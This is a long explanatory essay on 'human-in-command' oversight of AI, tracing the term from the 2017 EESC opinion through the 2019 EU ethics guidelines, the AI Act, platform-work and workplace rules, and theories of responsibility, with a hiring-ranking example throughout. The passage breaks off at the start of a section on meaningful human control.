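# Human-in-command oversight of AI and how it differs from technical monitoring

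## What a monitor does and what a human in command does

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by people who have some authority over how it runs or over what follows from its output. Anyone assigned to that work is an overseer, whatever their job title, but the scope of the work varies greatly. In the narrow role, technical monitoring, the overseer watches whether the system runs accurately, reliably and securely, and reports or stops faults. The broad role has been called "human-in-command" in European policy since 2017. A person in command oversees everything the system does, including its social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

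Suppose a firm gets far more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys AI software that scores each one against the job advertisement and ranks them. The recruiters read from the top and stop once they have enough people to interview. They never reach the applicant ranked 900th, who misses out without anyone deciding to reject them.

A technical monitor of this system has plenty to ask. Do the people near the top turn out to be good candidates? Does the same CV get the same score on Monday and on Friday? Has the order shifted since the last update? Can an applicant raise a score by hiding text in the file? Someone in command can ask all of that, and also:

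- Should the firm rank people at all?
- If so, for which jobs? Ranking warehouse applicants by years of experience may be harmless, and ranking apprentices that way makes little sense.
- By what criteria, and who picks them?
- Who can appeal against a low rank, and to whom?
- What would make the firm stop?

The two sets of questions overlap a little. Measuring accuracy is technical, but it depends on what the score is meant to predict. If the software learned from the firm's past hiring, an accurate ranking reproduces past managers' preferences. If it learned from performance reviews, it predicts those reviews, including any unfairness in them. The human in command is responsible for choosing what the system should predict, and a monitor measures how close it comes.

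### Where the term comes from

The term "human-in-command" entered European policy through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body in which employers, trade unions and civil-society groups comment on EU policy. *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion the committee wrote on its own initiative, called for an approach that covers all of AI's effects on society, good and bad. Members adopted it on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Official Journal (Polish edition: *Sztuczna inteligencja*, 2017). The rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the committee's Workers' Group.

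The recommendation is that machines should remain machines and people should keep control over them at all times. The EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that Muller meant more than technical control. She said people should also be in command of "if, when and how AI is used in ...". She also asked whether we want AI to do certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions, and whether we want to accept AI that may endanger our safety, privacy or autonomy.

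The opinion also describes the monitor's job fairly. The committee used "internal safety" to cover whether the system is robust enough to keep working, whether the algorithm crashes, whether it withstands hackers and whether it is reliable. "External safety" concerns the system's use in society, including in unfamiliar or critical situations and when it goes on learning after release. In a separate passage on transparency, the committee wanted it settled which decisions may go to AI, which may not, and when a person should step in. The applicant-ranking software could pass every test of internal safety even if nobody had settled those questions.

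It was less clear from the start who is in command. When the committee wrote about the future of work in general, it wanted governments, employers and unions to shape how AI enters the workplace. When it wrote about people working alongside machines, it put "human-in-command" in brackets after the individual worker's autonomy and control. Solal (2018) reported in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* that, a year later, Muller wanted people to take the high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's help. Where a machine decides, she wanted a human "in command" who could explain the reasons for the decision, which is a different task from deciding whether to have the system.

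### The definitions of 2019

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines. Muller was one of its 52 members. The group's first draft, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, contains neither her term "human-in-command" nor the two "loop" terms that later appeared beside it. Under its requirement "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", people should intervene earlier or more often as a system's impact on society grows, and someone who uses AI at work may deviate from what it recommends. The draft checklist includes a stop button. The closest the draft comes to command over the use of a system is a footnote about a right to decide "individually and collectively" how AI operates in a workplace.

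The term appeared within the next four months. Smuha (2019), who had coordinated the group, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that more than 500 commenters responded to the draft in a six-week consultation. In a January position paper, the EESC (2019) repeated its demand for a human-in-command approach. The group published the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. The EESC was probably the source of the wording, an inference based on Muller's seat in the group and the order of events.

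The final text has three definitions, which Pratesi and Siebert, in *Human Agency and Oversight*, restate:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** a person can intervene while the system is under design, and monitors it in operation.
- **Human-in-command:** a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its "broader economic, societal, legal and ethical impact", and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. This can include deciding against using it, setting how much discretion people have while they use it, or making sure that someone can override its decisions.

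"In the loop", "on the loop" and "in command" all describe what a person can do. In the hiring firm, a recruiter in the loop could step in before any score takes effect. An analyst on the loop could have shaped the software during design and would now watch it run. A personnel director in command could decide not to use the ranking for apprenticeships, let recruiters depart from it if they write down a reason, or stop using the software.

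Between 2017 and 2019, Muller's "if, when and how" narrowed to "when and how". People can still decide against using AI, but only in a particular situation. Muller's "we" meant a whole society deciding about AI in care and medicine, but now the decision belongs to whoever governs one system.

Smuha lists the Guidelines' seven requirements, in which "technical robustness and safety" is separate from "human agency and oversight". The robustness requirement covers resilience to attack, fall-back plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility, which is more or less everything a monitor checks. A firm that proves its ranking is accurate and hard to hack has therefore addressed robustness but has not yet shown anything about oversight. Societal wellbeing and accountability are also separate requirements, so the group did not make the overseer responsible for every broad question, although its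 definition of human-in-command extends into both.

Technical monitoring alone is the narrow end of a range of oversight roles, and official texts seldom prescribe it. Even the December 2018 draft let users go against a recommendation. Human-on-the-loop, which sounds the most like monitoring, also involves people in design. The EU AI Act directs human oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, a much wider concern than error rates. The narrow role is mainly useful as a baseline for measuring how much a real role has widened.

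### Two rival uses of the term

Later writers have used "human-in-command" in two ways. Some mean that a person sets policy but does not review individual decisions. Others mean that a person must approve any consequential action before it happens.

*Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025), a paper on customer support, uses "human-in-command" to mean that a human has the final say. An AI agent takes in the customer's request, gathers data and drafts a solution. A human agent must then review and approve the draft, send it and close the case. The paper's example is a Salesforce product that drafts service replies. The section heading calls the same model "human-in-control", which suggests how loosely these terms are used. Under the Guidelines' definitions, this arrangement is closer to human-in-the-loop, because the person steps in at every cycle. It doesn't give that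 person a say over whether the company should use AI to answer customers.

Remote authority often has other names. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "over the loop", meaning that the person sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This works at large scale, but the person sees harm to individuals late. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a book on systems in which AI agents act for a company, illustrates the role with an employee called Camille, whose old job kept her up late comparing system logs. She now drafts the rules for the agents, gets colleagues to co-sign them, and checks afterwards what the agents did. The book places the human "not in every act, but where the rules are ...". Camille still decides on acts that commit the company, so her authority is not entirely remote. The book also says that nobody has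 measured any of this yet.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use "human-in-command" in two ways. They introduce it as governance-level accountability, where people keep ultimate authority over a system's objectives, as in public policy or defence. But their worked example is a clinical-trial researcher who reviews an AI system's safety predictions and approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations.

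Under these uses, different people are in command at the hiring firm. If command means remote authority, the personnel director is in command, though the director may never have seen any applicant's rank. If it means final say, the recruiter who signs each rejection is in command, even if the recruiter has no right to ask why the firm ranks people. A study of recruiters approving rankings therefore reveals little about what happens when a director can abolish the ranking.

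From here on, "human-in-command" has the meaning given in the 2019 Guidelines, which includes the authority to decide whether, when and how to use a system, and the power to make overrides possible. It does not require anyone to review every decision. A person is in command because they can decide, for example, whether a recruiter must read every application in the bottom half of the list, even if they decide against it.

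Another reason to keep approval and command apart is that a person can approve every output without meaningfully overseeing the system. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish people whose contribution a process needs before it can produce any output from people who stand outside its normal course and can correct it. The recruiter whose click releases each rejection letter belongs to the first group. Baum and Laux argue that if she clicks out of routine, she provides no meaningful oversight, and that an analyst who is not involved in every decision but can really monitor and intervene may provide more. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its reliability justifies, makes routine clicking a realistic danger. Baum and Laux's account is stricter than that of the Guidelines. They define an overseer as someone on the loop, whereas the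 expert group counted being in the loop as one way to achieve oversight.

*Humanwashing* (2026) rejects the loop metaphor altogether, arguing that it obscures how people and machines combine to produce a decision. A typical definition of human-in-the-loop asks for human input "at some level", which is vague enough to mean practically nothing. This criticism seems right about the label by itself, and the remedy is to spell out what the person may do.

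### Questions, powers and stage

An overseer's role can widen in three independent ways: the questions they may ask, the powers they hold, and the stage at which they act. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) similarly sorts oversight by what, when and who, but its "who" covers skills and whether one person or a team does the work. Powers need a separate category because a highly skilled overseer can have none.

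The firm might, for example, ask its analyst to track how many older applicants reach an interview, as well as the error rate. Her work then covers a social effect of the system, but if she can only report on it, her powers are the same as before.

Powers to intervene in an AI system differ in scope, and organisations usually spread them over several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist can override one output, a governance committee can limit the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. The hiring firm could similarly let a recruiter move one applicant up, a committee confine ranking to some jobs, and a director switch the AI off.

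Formal authority may also be of little use in practice. A June 2026 commentary in FedScoop, a news site on technology in the US government, criticizes debates about oversight for focusing too much on whether a human reviewer exists and neglecting the authority that person has. The reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional backing to challenge the system. GARP, an association of risk professionals, published a similar warning that August and added that a person may get a choice only after the consequential action has begun.

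*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes synchronous oversight, during operation, from asynchronous oversight, afterwards, and anticipatory oversight, in advance. Research on oversight usually concerns people who watch a system while it runs. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends human involvement much further, from the first requirements through design, deployment and use to governance, and the FedScoop commentary likewise has governance begin with procurement. This matters a lot for the applicants, because once the firm has bought the software and cut its recruiting staff to match, it can in theory still decide not to rank people, but doing so would be expensive.

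The stage at which a person oversees an AI system also determines what they can see. They may set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of actions, inspect the result or investigate an incident. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that each position comes with different information, delay and workload. For example, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a small error in one of its steps.

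*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that as AI agents carry out longer chains of actions on their own, it becomes impossible for people to approve each one. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility, together with monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems. Approval requirements can loosen as an agent proves reliable. Under the Consensus, developers and deployers (the organisations that use the system) choose the decision points and judge when an agent is reliable enough to be given more freedom. Making those choices is a power of command, even if the people at the checkpoints only monitor.

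Five people connected with the hiring firm could hold these roles:

| Person | May ask | Can do | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst with a dashboard | Is the ranking accurate, stable and secure? | Report or stop a fault | While the system runs |
| Recruiter | Does this applicant deserve a better place? | Override one result | At each decision |
| Staff representative | Anything, including whether to rank people | Advise | Before the purchase |
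| Outside auditor | Is the ranking fair and lawful? | Publish findings | Afterwards |
| Personnel director | Anything | Set rules, limit use, end it | At every stage |

Only the director is fully in command. The staff representative may ask the broadest questions, and at the best time, but cannot make anyone listen. The recruiter can change an applicant's outcome immediately but has no authority to ask why applicants are ranked at all. An experiment that gives people an override button puts them in the recruiter's position, and a survey of firms that consult staff about new software describes the representative's, so neither directly tests what the director's role would do.

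## What laws and agreements ask of the people who oversee AI

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates most of the powers that "human-in-command" covers and divides them among several parties, though it does not use the term. In EU law, the provider is the body that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider, the firm is the deployer, and the overseer is whoever the firm picks.

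The Act's oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A provider can sometimes exempt its system by showing that it does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, but this exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. Scoring applicants on how well they are likely to do a job is profiling, so the ranking software is almost certainly high-risk.

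### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after this year's amendments.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and build a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Human-in-command oversight covers a longer period because it begins before anyone has bought the system.

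Under Paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they come from using the system as intended or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right, so a ranking that pushes older applicants down is the overseer's concern even when the scores are stable and the software never crashes. Technical monitoring alone would not satisfy this paragraph. But the aim leaves out some effects that the 2019 Guidelines included. For example, if the firm's junior recruiters never learn to judge a CV because the software does it for them, that effect is hard to fit under health, safety or fundamental rights.

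Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The software company might add a button that removes an applicant from the ranking, or write in its instructions that recruiters should read a sample from the bottom half. Either way, the provider must identify the measures before the system goes on sale, when it may know little about any particular customer.

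Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| What the overseer must be able to do | Role | Example at the hiring firm |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Technical monitoring | Notice that scores shifted after an update |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Both | Remember that a high score is not a reason in itself |
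| Interpret the output correctly | Both | Know whether "92" means a 92% match or a place above 92% of applicants |
| Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Human-in-command, for particular cases | Read the apprenticeship applications without the ranking |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Depends on the reason | Halt the ranking because it is faulty, or because it is unfair |

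Only the first ability belongs purely to a monitor. The stop button is harder to classify. A monitor also stops faults, so a button that the analyst may press only when the software breaks adds nothing to the narrow role. But the paragraph does not limit the reasons for pressing it, and someone who may stop a system that is working properly has much more power than a monitor.

The fourth ability comes closest to the 2019 definition of human-in-command and has the same limit, because it lets the overseer decide against the system "in any particular situation". The Act does not define "situation", which could mean one applicant, one vacancy or every apprenticeship the firm ever offers. On the narrowest reading, the overseer has only the recruiter's power to move one person up the list. A generous reading adds some of the personnel director's powers, but neither reading clearly lets the overseer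 abolish the ranking.

Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to an overseer's informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene". In 2017 Muller had wanted people in command of if, when and how AI is *used*. The recital applies the same wording to someone supervising a system that another person has already decided to use.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers may waive this two-person check for police, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. No other part of Article 14 requires a person to approve an output before anyone acts on it, so the article does not require the hiring firm to have someone approve each rejection.

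### The deployer decides whether to use it

Article 14 describes what a system must make possible, but a recruiter with a working override button could still have a manager who forbids her to use it. Article 26 partly addresses this problem by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). The July amendments did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms.

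This authority presumably means authority to use the powers in Article 14, since the duty would otherwise be pointless. But the next paragraph leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's measures. The firm can give the job to the analyst, the recruiter or the director. It doesn't have to include that person in the decision to buy the software, and Article 26 does not protect overseers whose overrides displease their managers.

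So the firm still decides whether to use the system, within a few limits. If it has reason to think that using the ranking as instructed puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 5 also bans some uses for every firm, including AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Instead of leaving that decision to a firm's director, society as a whole makes it, as Muller wanted.

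The AI Act mostly gives the people affected by high-risk systems a right to information. An employer must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it puts a high-risk system into use at the workplace. This duty covers workers who "will be subject to" the system, so on a strict reading a tool that ranks only outside applicants might not trigger it. The firm must still tell applicants that it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a resulting decision can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. An applicant ranked 900th may therefore find out why nobody read her application, but the Act does not entitle her to have a person read it.

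Article 27 comes closest to making deployers consider in advance whether to use a system at all. Certain deployers must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Under the 2024 text, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it could harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but they can go ahead without its permission, even if they find serious risks.

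The hiring firm probably wouldn't have to do even that assessment. Article 27 covers public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that ranked nurses with this software would have to do the assessment, but a private furniture maker using the same software would not. The furniture maker may still have to do a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. That assessment is useful, but it starts from the processing of personal data, and the question of whether to rank people at all can easily be overlooked.

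Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is where most of a technical monitor's subject matter sits. Providers must:

- reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions;
- make the system resilient to errors and faults, for example with backups;
- where the system goes on learning, keep biased outputs from feeding back into it;
- protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data.

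These are requirements for the product, and the Act keeps them separate from oversight, as the 2019 Guidelines did.

### The high-risk duties do not apply yet

None of these high-risk duties binds the hiring firm yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I), the date is now 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists both dates beside the deployer's duties. Under the 2024 text, a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so a firm that bought its software early might not be bound until even later.

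The amendments also took machinery and its AI safety components out of the directly applicable high-risk rules. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this change. They give the example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate law on machinery, and Ståhl and Romani fear that the driver will be blamed in the meantime.

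A standard is supposed to supply the practical detail that Article 14 lacks, such as how fast a stop button must work or how a provider can demonstrate that overseers understand the output. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are working on prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A separate part, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. The oversight standard is still a draft, as "prEN" indicates. Authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the articles it covers only once it is finished and the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. Even then, it will mostly guide the people who build systems, and it cannot decide who in the hiring firm may use an override.

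### Rules written for workplaces

European employers and unions had agreed on some of this before the AI Act existed. In June 2020 their EU-level organisations, known as the European social partners, signed a framework agreement on digitalisation. In its chapter on AI and "guaranteeing the human in control principle", they agreed that people should keep control over machines and AI at work, and that those who deploy AI should assess its risks, including risks to workers' psychological safety.

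Under the chapter, an employer that uses AI in recruitment, promotion, dismissal or performance analysis should tell people so, and an affected worker can request human intervention or contest the decision. This goes further than Article 26 of the AI Act. But the agreement is legally weak, because the signatories undertook to have their national members carry it out in line with each country's practices and did not ask the EU to turn it into a directive. A rejected applicant generally cannot enforce it in court.

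The strongest oversight duties in European labour law apply to platform work, meaning jobs that people get through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) describes a fictional courier who wakes up to find her account restricted for "violating platform rules". The message does not name the rule, and she has nobody to ask.

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a courier's account. The platform must give the courier written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and a contact person to discuss it with. She can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her.

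Article 10 of the directive also widens the overseer's role. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect people's working conditions and equal treatment, and they must involve workers' representatives. As in the AI Act, the people who do this need competence, training and authority, but the directive expressly includes the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. If they find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, where appropriate by changing the system or no longer using it.

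This rule comes closer to human-in-command than any other discussed here, because its regular evaluation covers broad questions and is backed by real powers. But the platform's management keeps the final decision, and workers' representatives take part in the evaluation without a veto. The evaluation also comes late, when the system is already running, though a separate article requires platforms to inform and consult representatives before they introduce a system.

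The deadline for writing the directive into national law was 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on that day the Commission was still urging governments to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively". Human Rights Watch (2026) had made a similar appeal two days earlier. A directive binds governments, so if the courier's country has not passed a law, she generally cannot rely on the directive in a dispute with a private platform.

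### The Quality Jobs Act

Most workers do not work through platforms, so the Platform Work Directive does not protect them, even if software assigns their shifts. The European Commission intends to address algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, in a broader proposal called the Quality Jobs Act. In a 2025 resolution, the European Parliament had asked for a proposal that secures human oversight of automated monitoring and decision-making at work, but it wanted the Commission to assess the effects on competitiveness and small firms first.

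The Commission has not adopted the proposal yet. It consulted employers and unions for a second time from July to 28 September 2026. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas, alongside workplace safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. During that consultation, the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several laws, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. The building workers' federation EFBWW reports that 800 workers from construction, transport, food and hospitality rallied outside the Commission's headquarters on 1 December, ahead of the proposal's publication.

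The proposal's contents are known only from leaks. Sina's *欧盟拟立法限制AI读取员工脑数据，防范“职场脑力监控”* (2026), a Chinese news item of 9 December, relays a report by POLITICO, whose journalists saw three undated drafts. The proposal was then due to be published on 15 December. One draft reserves dismissal, disciplinary action and other important decisions for a natural person. All three would stop employers from using AI on brain data to assess workers' cognitive abilities, though some make an exception for monitoring fatigue, attention and stress where safety requires it.

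If the final text keeps the rule on dismissals, it will extend part of the courier's protection to ordinary employees. But the rule only requires approval, so a manager who signs whatever the software recommends would formally comply. On 7 December, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked the Commission to wait until January 2027, saying the drafts could weaken rights that workers already have. Any proposal would need the agreement of Parliament and the national governments, so employers will not have to follow it for some years.

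### Do workers need a new right?

Employers and unions both endorse human-in-command. They disagree about whether it needs another law.

The ETUC wants the Quality Jobs Act to include "the human in command principle", which includes a right for workers to challenge and overturn automated decisions. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, repeats the demand. In *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way*, the ETUC had earlier called the principle "human-in-control", as the 2020 agreement does. In Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), David Espinosa Gutiérrez of the services federation UNI Europa says that workers must be involved "even before new AI systems are introduced".

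The Employers' Group of the EESC, the committee that issued the 2017 opinion, also accepts the principle. It holds that existing law already secures human command if authorities enforce it properly. The group argued this in a 2025 counter-opinion, which the committee rejected by 136 votes to 112. In March 2026 the committee adopted a further opinion, on AI and algorithmic management, by 157 votes to 77. The EESC (2026) describes this opinion as a roadmap for AI that strengthens workers' rights and improves jobs.

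A large minority disagreed with the majority's approach in both votes. The employers' side fell from 45% of the votes cast for or against to 33%, but this may not mean that it lost support, because the two votes were on different texts and a member can dislike a counter-opinion without liking the opinion it opposes. The committee only gives advice.

The hiring firm example supports the employers' view of existing law more than one might expect. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows them because a contract requires them or the person has consented, that person can obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human involvement as an example. The applicant ranked 900th, whose file nobody opened, therefore has a good argument that she can already demand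 human intervention. If few applicants do so, enforcement and publicity might help them more than a new statute.

A recruiter glanced at the file of the applicant ranked 40th, saw her mediocre score and moved on. The firm will say that Article 22 does not apply because a person took part. She might respond by citing a 2023 ruling from the EU's Court of Justice that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. But she would have to prove how strongly the recruiter relied on her score. The unions' proposed right to challenge any decision that software had *supported* would spare her from having to prove this, provided that it covers applicants, who are not yet workers.

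Even full enforcement would also leave gaps. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that the AI Act does not cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI. If the hiring firm replaced its model with a fixed formula, such as two points for each year of experience and five for a degree, it could probably avoid the Act while ranking people just as harshly. Aloisi and De Stefano add that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. That seems right, since privacy law was not meant to regulate the pace of work.

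The employers' claim is also hard to test for now, because the AI Act's duties on recruitment software start in December 2027 and nobody knows how well authorities will enforce them. This could be a reason to wait before adding another law, or to doubt that existing law achieves much today.

Even with the right that the unions want, a worker could overturn only individual decisions. The biggest decision, whether the firm should rank people at all, is a matter for whoever bargains with management before the firm buys the system. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore put more weight on collective bargaining over the introduction and design of systems than on consultation shortly before installation. Some national law already takes this approach. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's consent to its guidelines for selecting recruits, including when it uses AI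 to draw them up, and an arbitration board decides if the two cannot agree. Staff representatives in a German firm may thus share in command over the criteria, which is more than Article 26 would give them.

### The British call for human control

Britain is outside all these EU rules. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) contrasts the AI Act's coming oversight duties with the British approach, in which regulators apply general principles sector by sector. In the call centres Pannini and Benassi studied, managers often consulted worker representatives only after deciding to adopt AI.

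On 30 November 2026 UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

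Burnham worried mainly that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Here, control means that people can still direct or stop the most advanced systems, whoever owns them, which has little to do with who may overrule a score in a personnel department.

The speech creates no obligations. If the G20 adopts a compact, the governments that sign it will have made a political promise. Other governments could criticise them for breaking it, but a court normally could not enforce it. Companies would have new duties only if a country then passed a law. Business Quarter (2026), in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill. British data protection law already lets people contest significant decisions made by a machine alone. A call-centre worker in Manchester whose manager cuts her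 bonus after looking at an AI score would probably not be covered, and the compact would not give her a way to challenge the cut.

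## Who is responsible when the role widens

A law or an employer can put someone in charge of overseeing an AI system, but that does not settle whether the person deserves blame when the system does harm. Philosophers usually judge blame by control and knowledge, holding people responsible for what they do if they could choose among real alternatives and knew the relevant facts.

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can leave nobody who meets those conditions. With an ordinary product, the instructions divide responsibility between maker and user. Someone who lights a candle in the normal way and burns down the house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users should not expect a candle to explode.

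A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift in a tall office building that adapts to the traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift's behaviour came from what it had learned in that building. Careful programming would not have helped much, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to answer for the harm.

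Suppose the hiring firm's ranking software keeps learning from which applicants the recruiters invite. Over one autumn, it learns to rank people lower if they took a year off to care for a parent. Nobody at the software company wrote that rule, and the recruiters never notice it because the people it affects are at the bottom of the list.

The responsibility gap here is smaller than Matthias's argument suggests. He thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, because nothing simpler could explore planets or control traffic. But the hiring firm could manage without one by employing a few more recruiters, so somebody chose to use software that would keep learning. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* an adaptive lift without a proper warning.

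He also dismisses statistics, arguing that knowing how most lifts perform guarantees nothing about a particular one. That objection is fair when someone has to predict a single ranking, but statistics are very useful for deciding whether to rank people at all. A director who learns that the software badly misjudges one applicant in 20 can't tell which one, but she can decide whether that error rate is acceptable. Widening the role can therefore close part of the gap, as long as the person in command knows roughly what can go wrong.

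### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, expand control and knowledge into four conditions. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they ask what a person would need in order to do that reliably. Here is how the firm's analyst, who only monitors, and its personnel director, who is in command, measure up:

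| Condition | What it requires | Analyst | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects | Can stop faulty software, but can't touch the criteria | Can change, limit or end the ranking |
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the risk and about what would reduce it | Sees error rates, and perhaps nothing about who loses out | Relies on what other people report |
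| Self-control | Being able to choose a course of action and follow it through | At risk if the dashboard is so dull that her mind wanders | Rarely a problem, as she does no routine watching |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due | Likely, since she gains nothing from a fault | Doubtful if she chose the software and wants it to succeed |

The requirement of causal power rules out people who can only watch, as well as what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that management routinely ignores. The power can be modest, though. For software that assesses university applications, they think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

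On this account, people are responsible for particular aspects of the world, so the analyst can be fully responsible for catching a crash and not at all responsible for what happens to older applicants, if she has no data on age and no say over the criteria. The director's responsibility is harder to judge because she has by far the most power but possibly the least knowledge, as she may not have opened an application in years. Her intentions may also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager cannot do both.

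The paper's boldest claim is that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This follows from the definitions. Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as having causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and adding fitting intentions completes their four conditions for effectiveness.

A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high scores for applicants of colour is responsible for what he does, but he is not an effective overseer. A conscientious recruiter whose overrides never reach the hiring manager is not effective either, but she isn't responsible for the unfair result because she could not have changed it. So a firm cannot both excuse a failure by saying that its overseer had no real influence and blame her for it.

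How much power or knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the context, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately set no threshold. That makes the account flexible, but it also lets a firm declare almost anyone effective enough. A more philosophical worry is that the definitions seem to excuse people too easily when they could have known better. A recruiter who skips the training does not understand what a score of 92 means, so she lacks epistemic access at the time, but most people would still blame her for skipping the training.

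### Following responsibility back up the chain

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer an answer to that kind of case which also applies to people who don't monitor the system themselves. They started from autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

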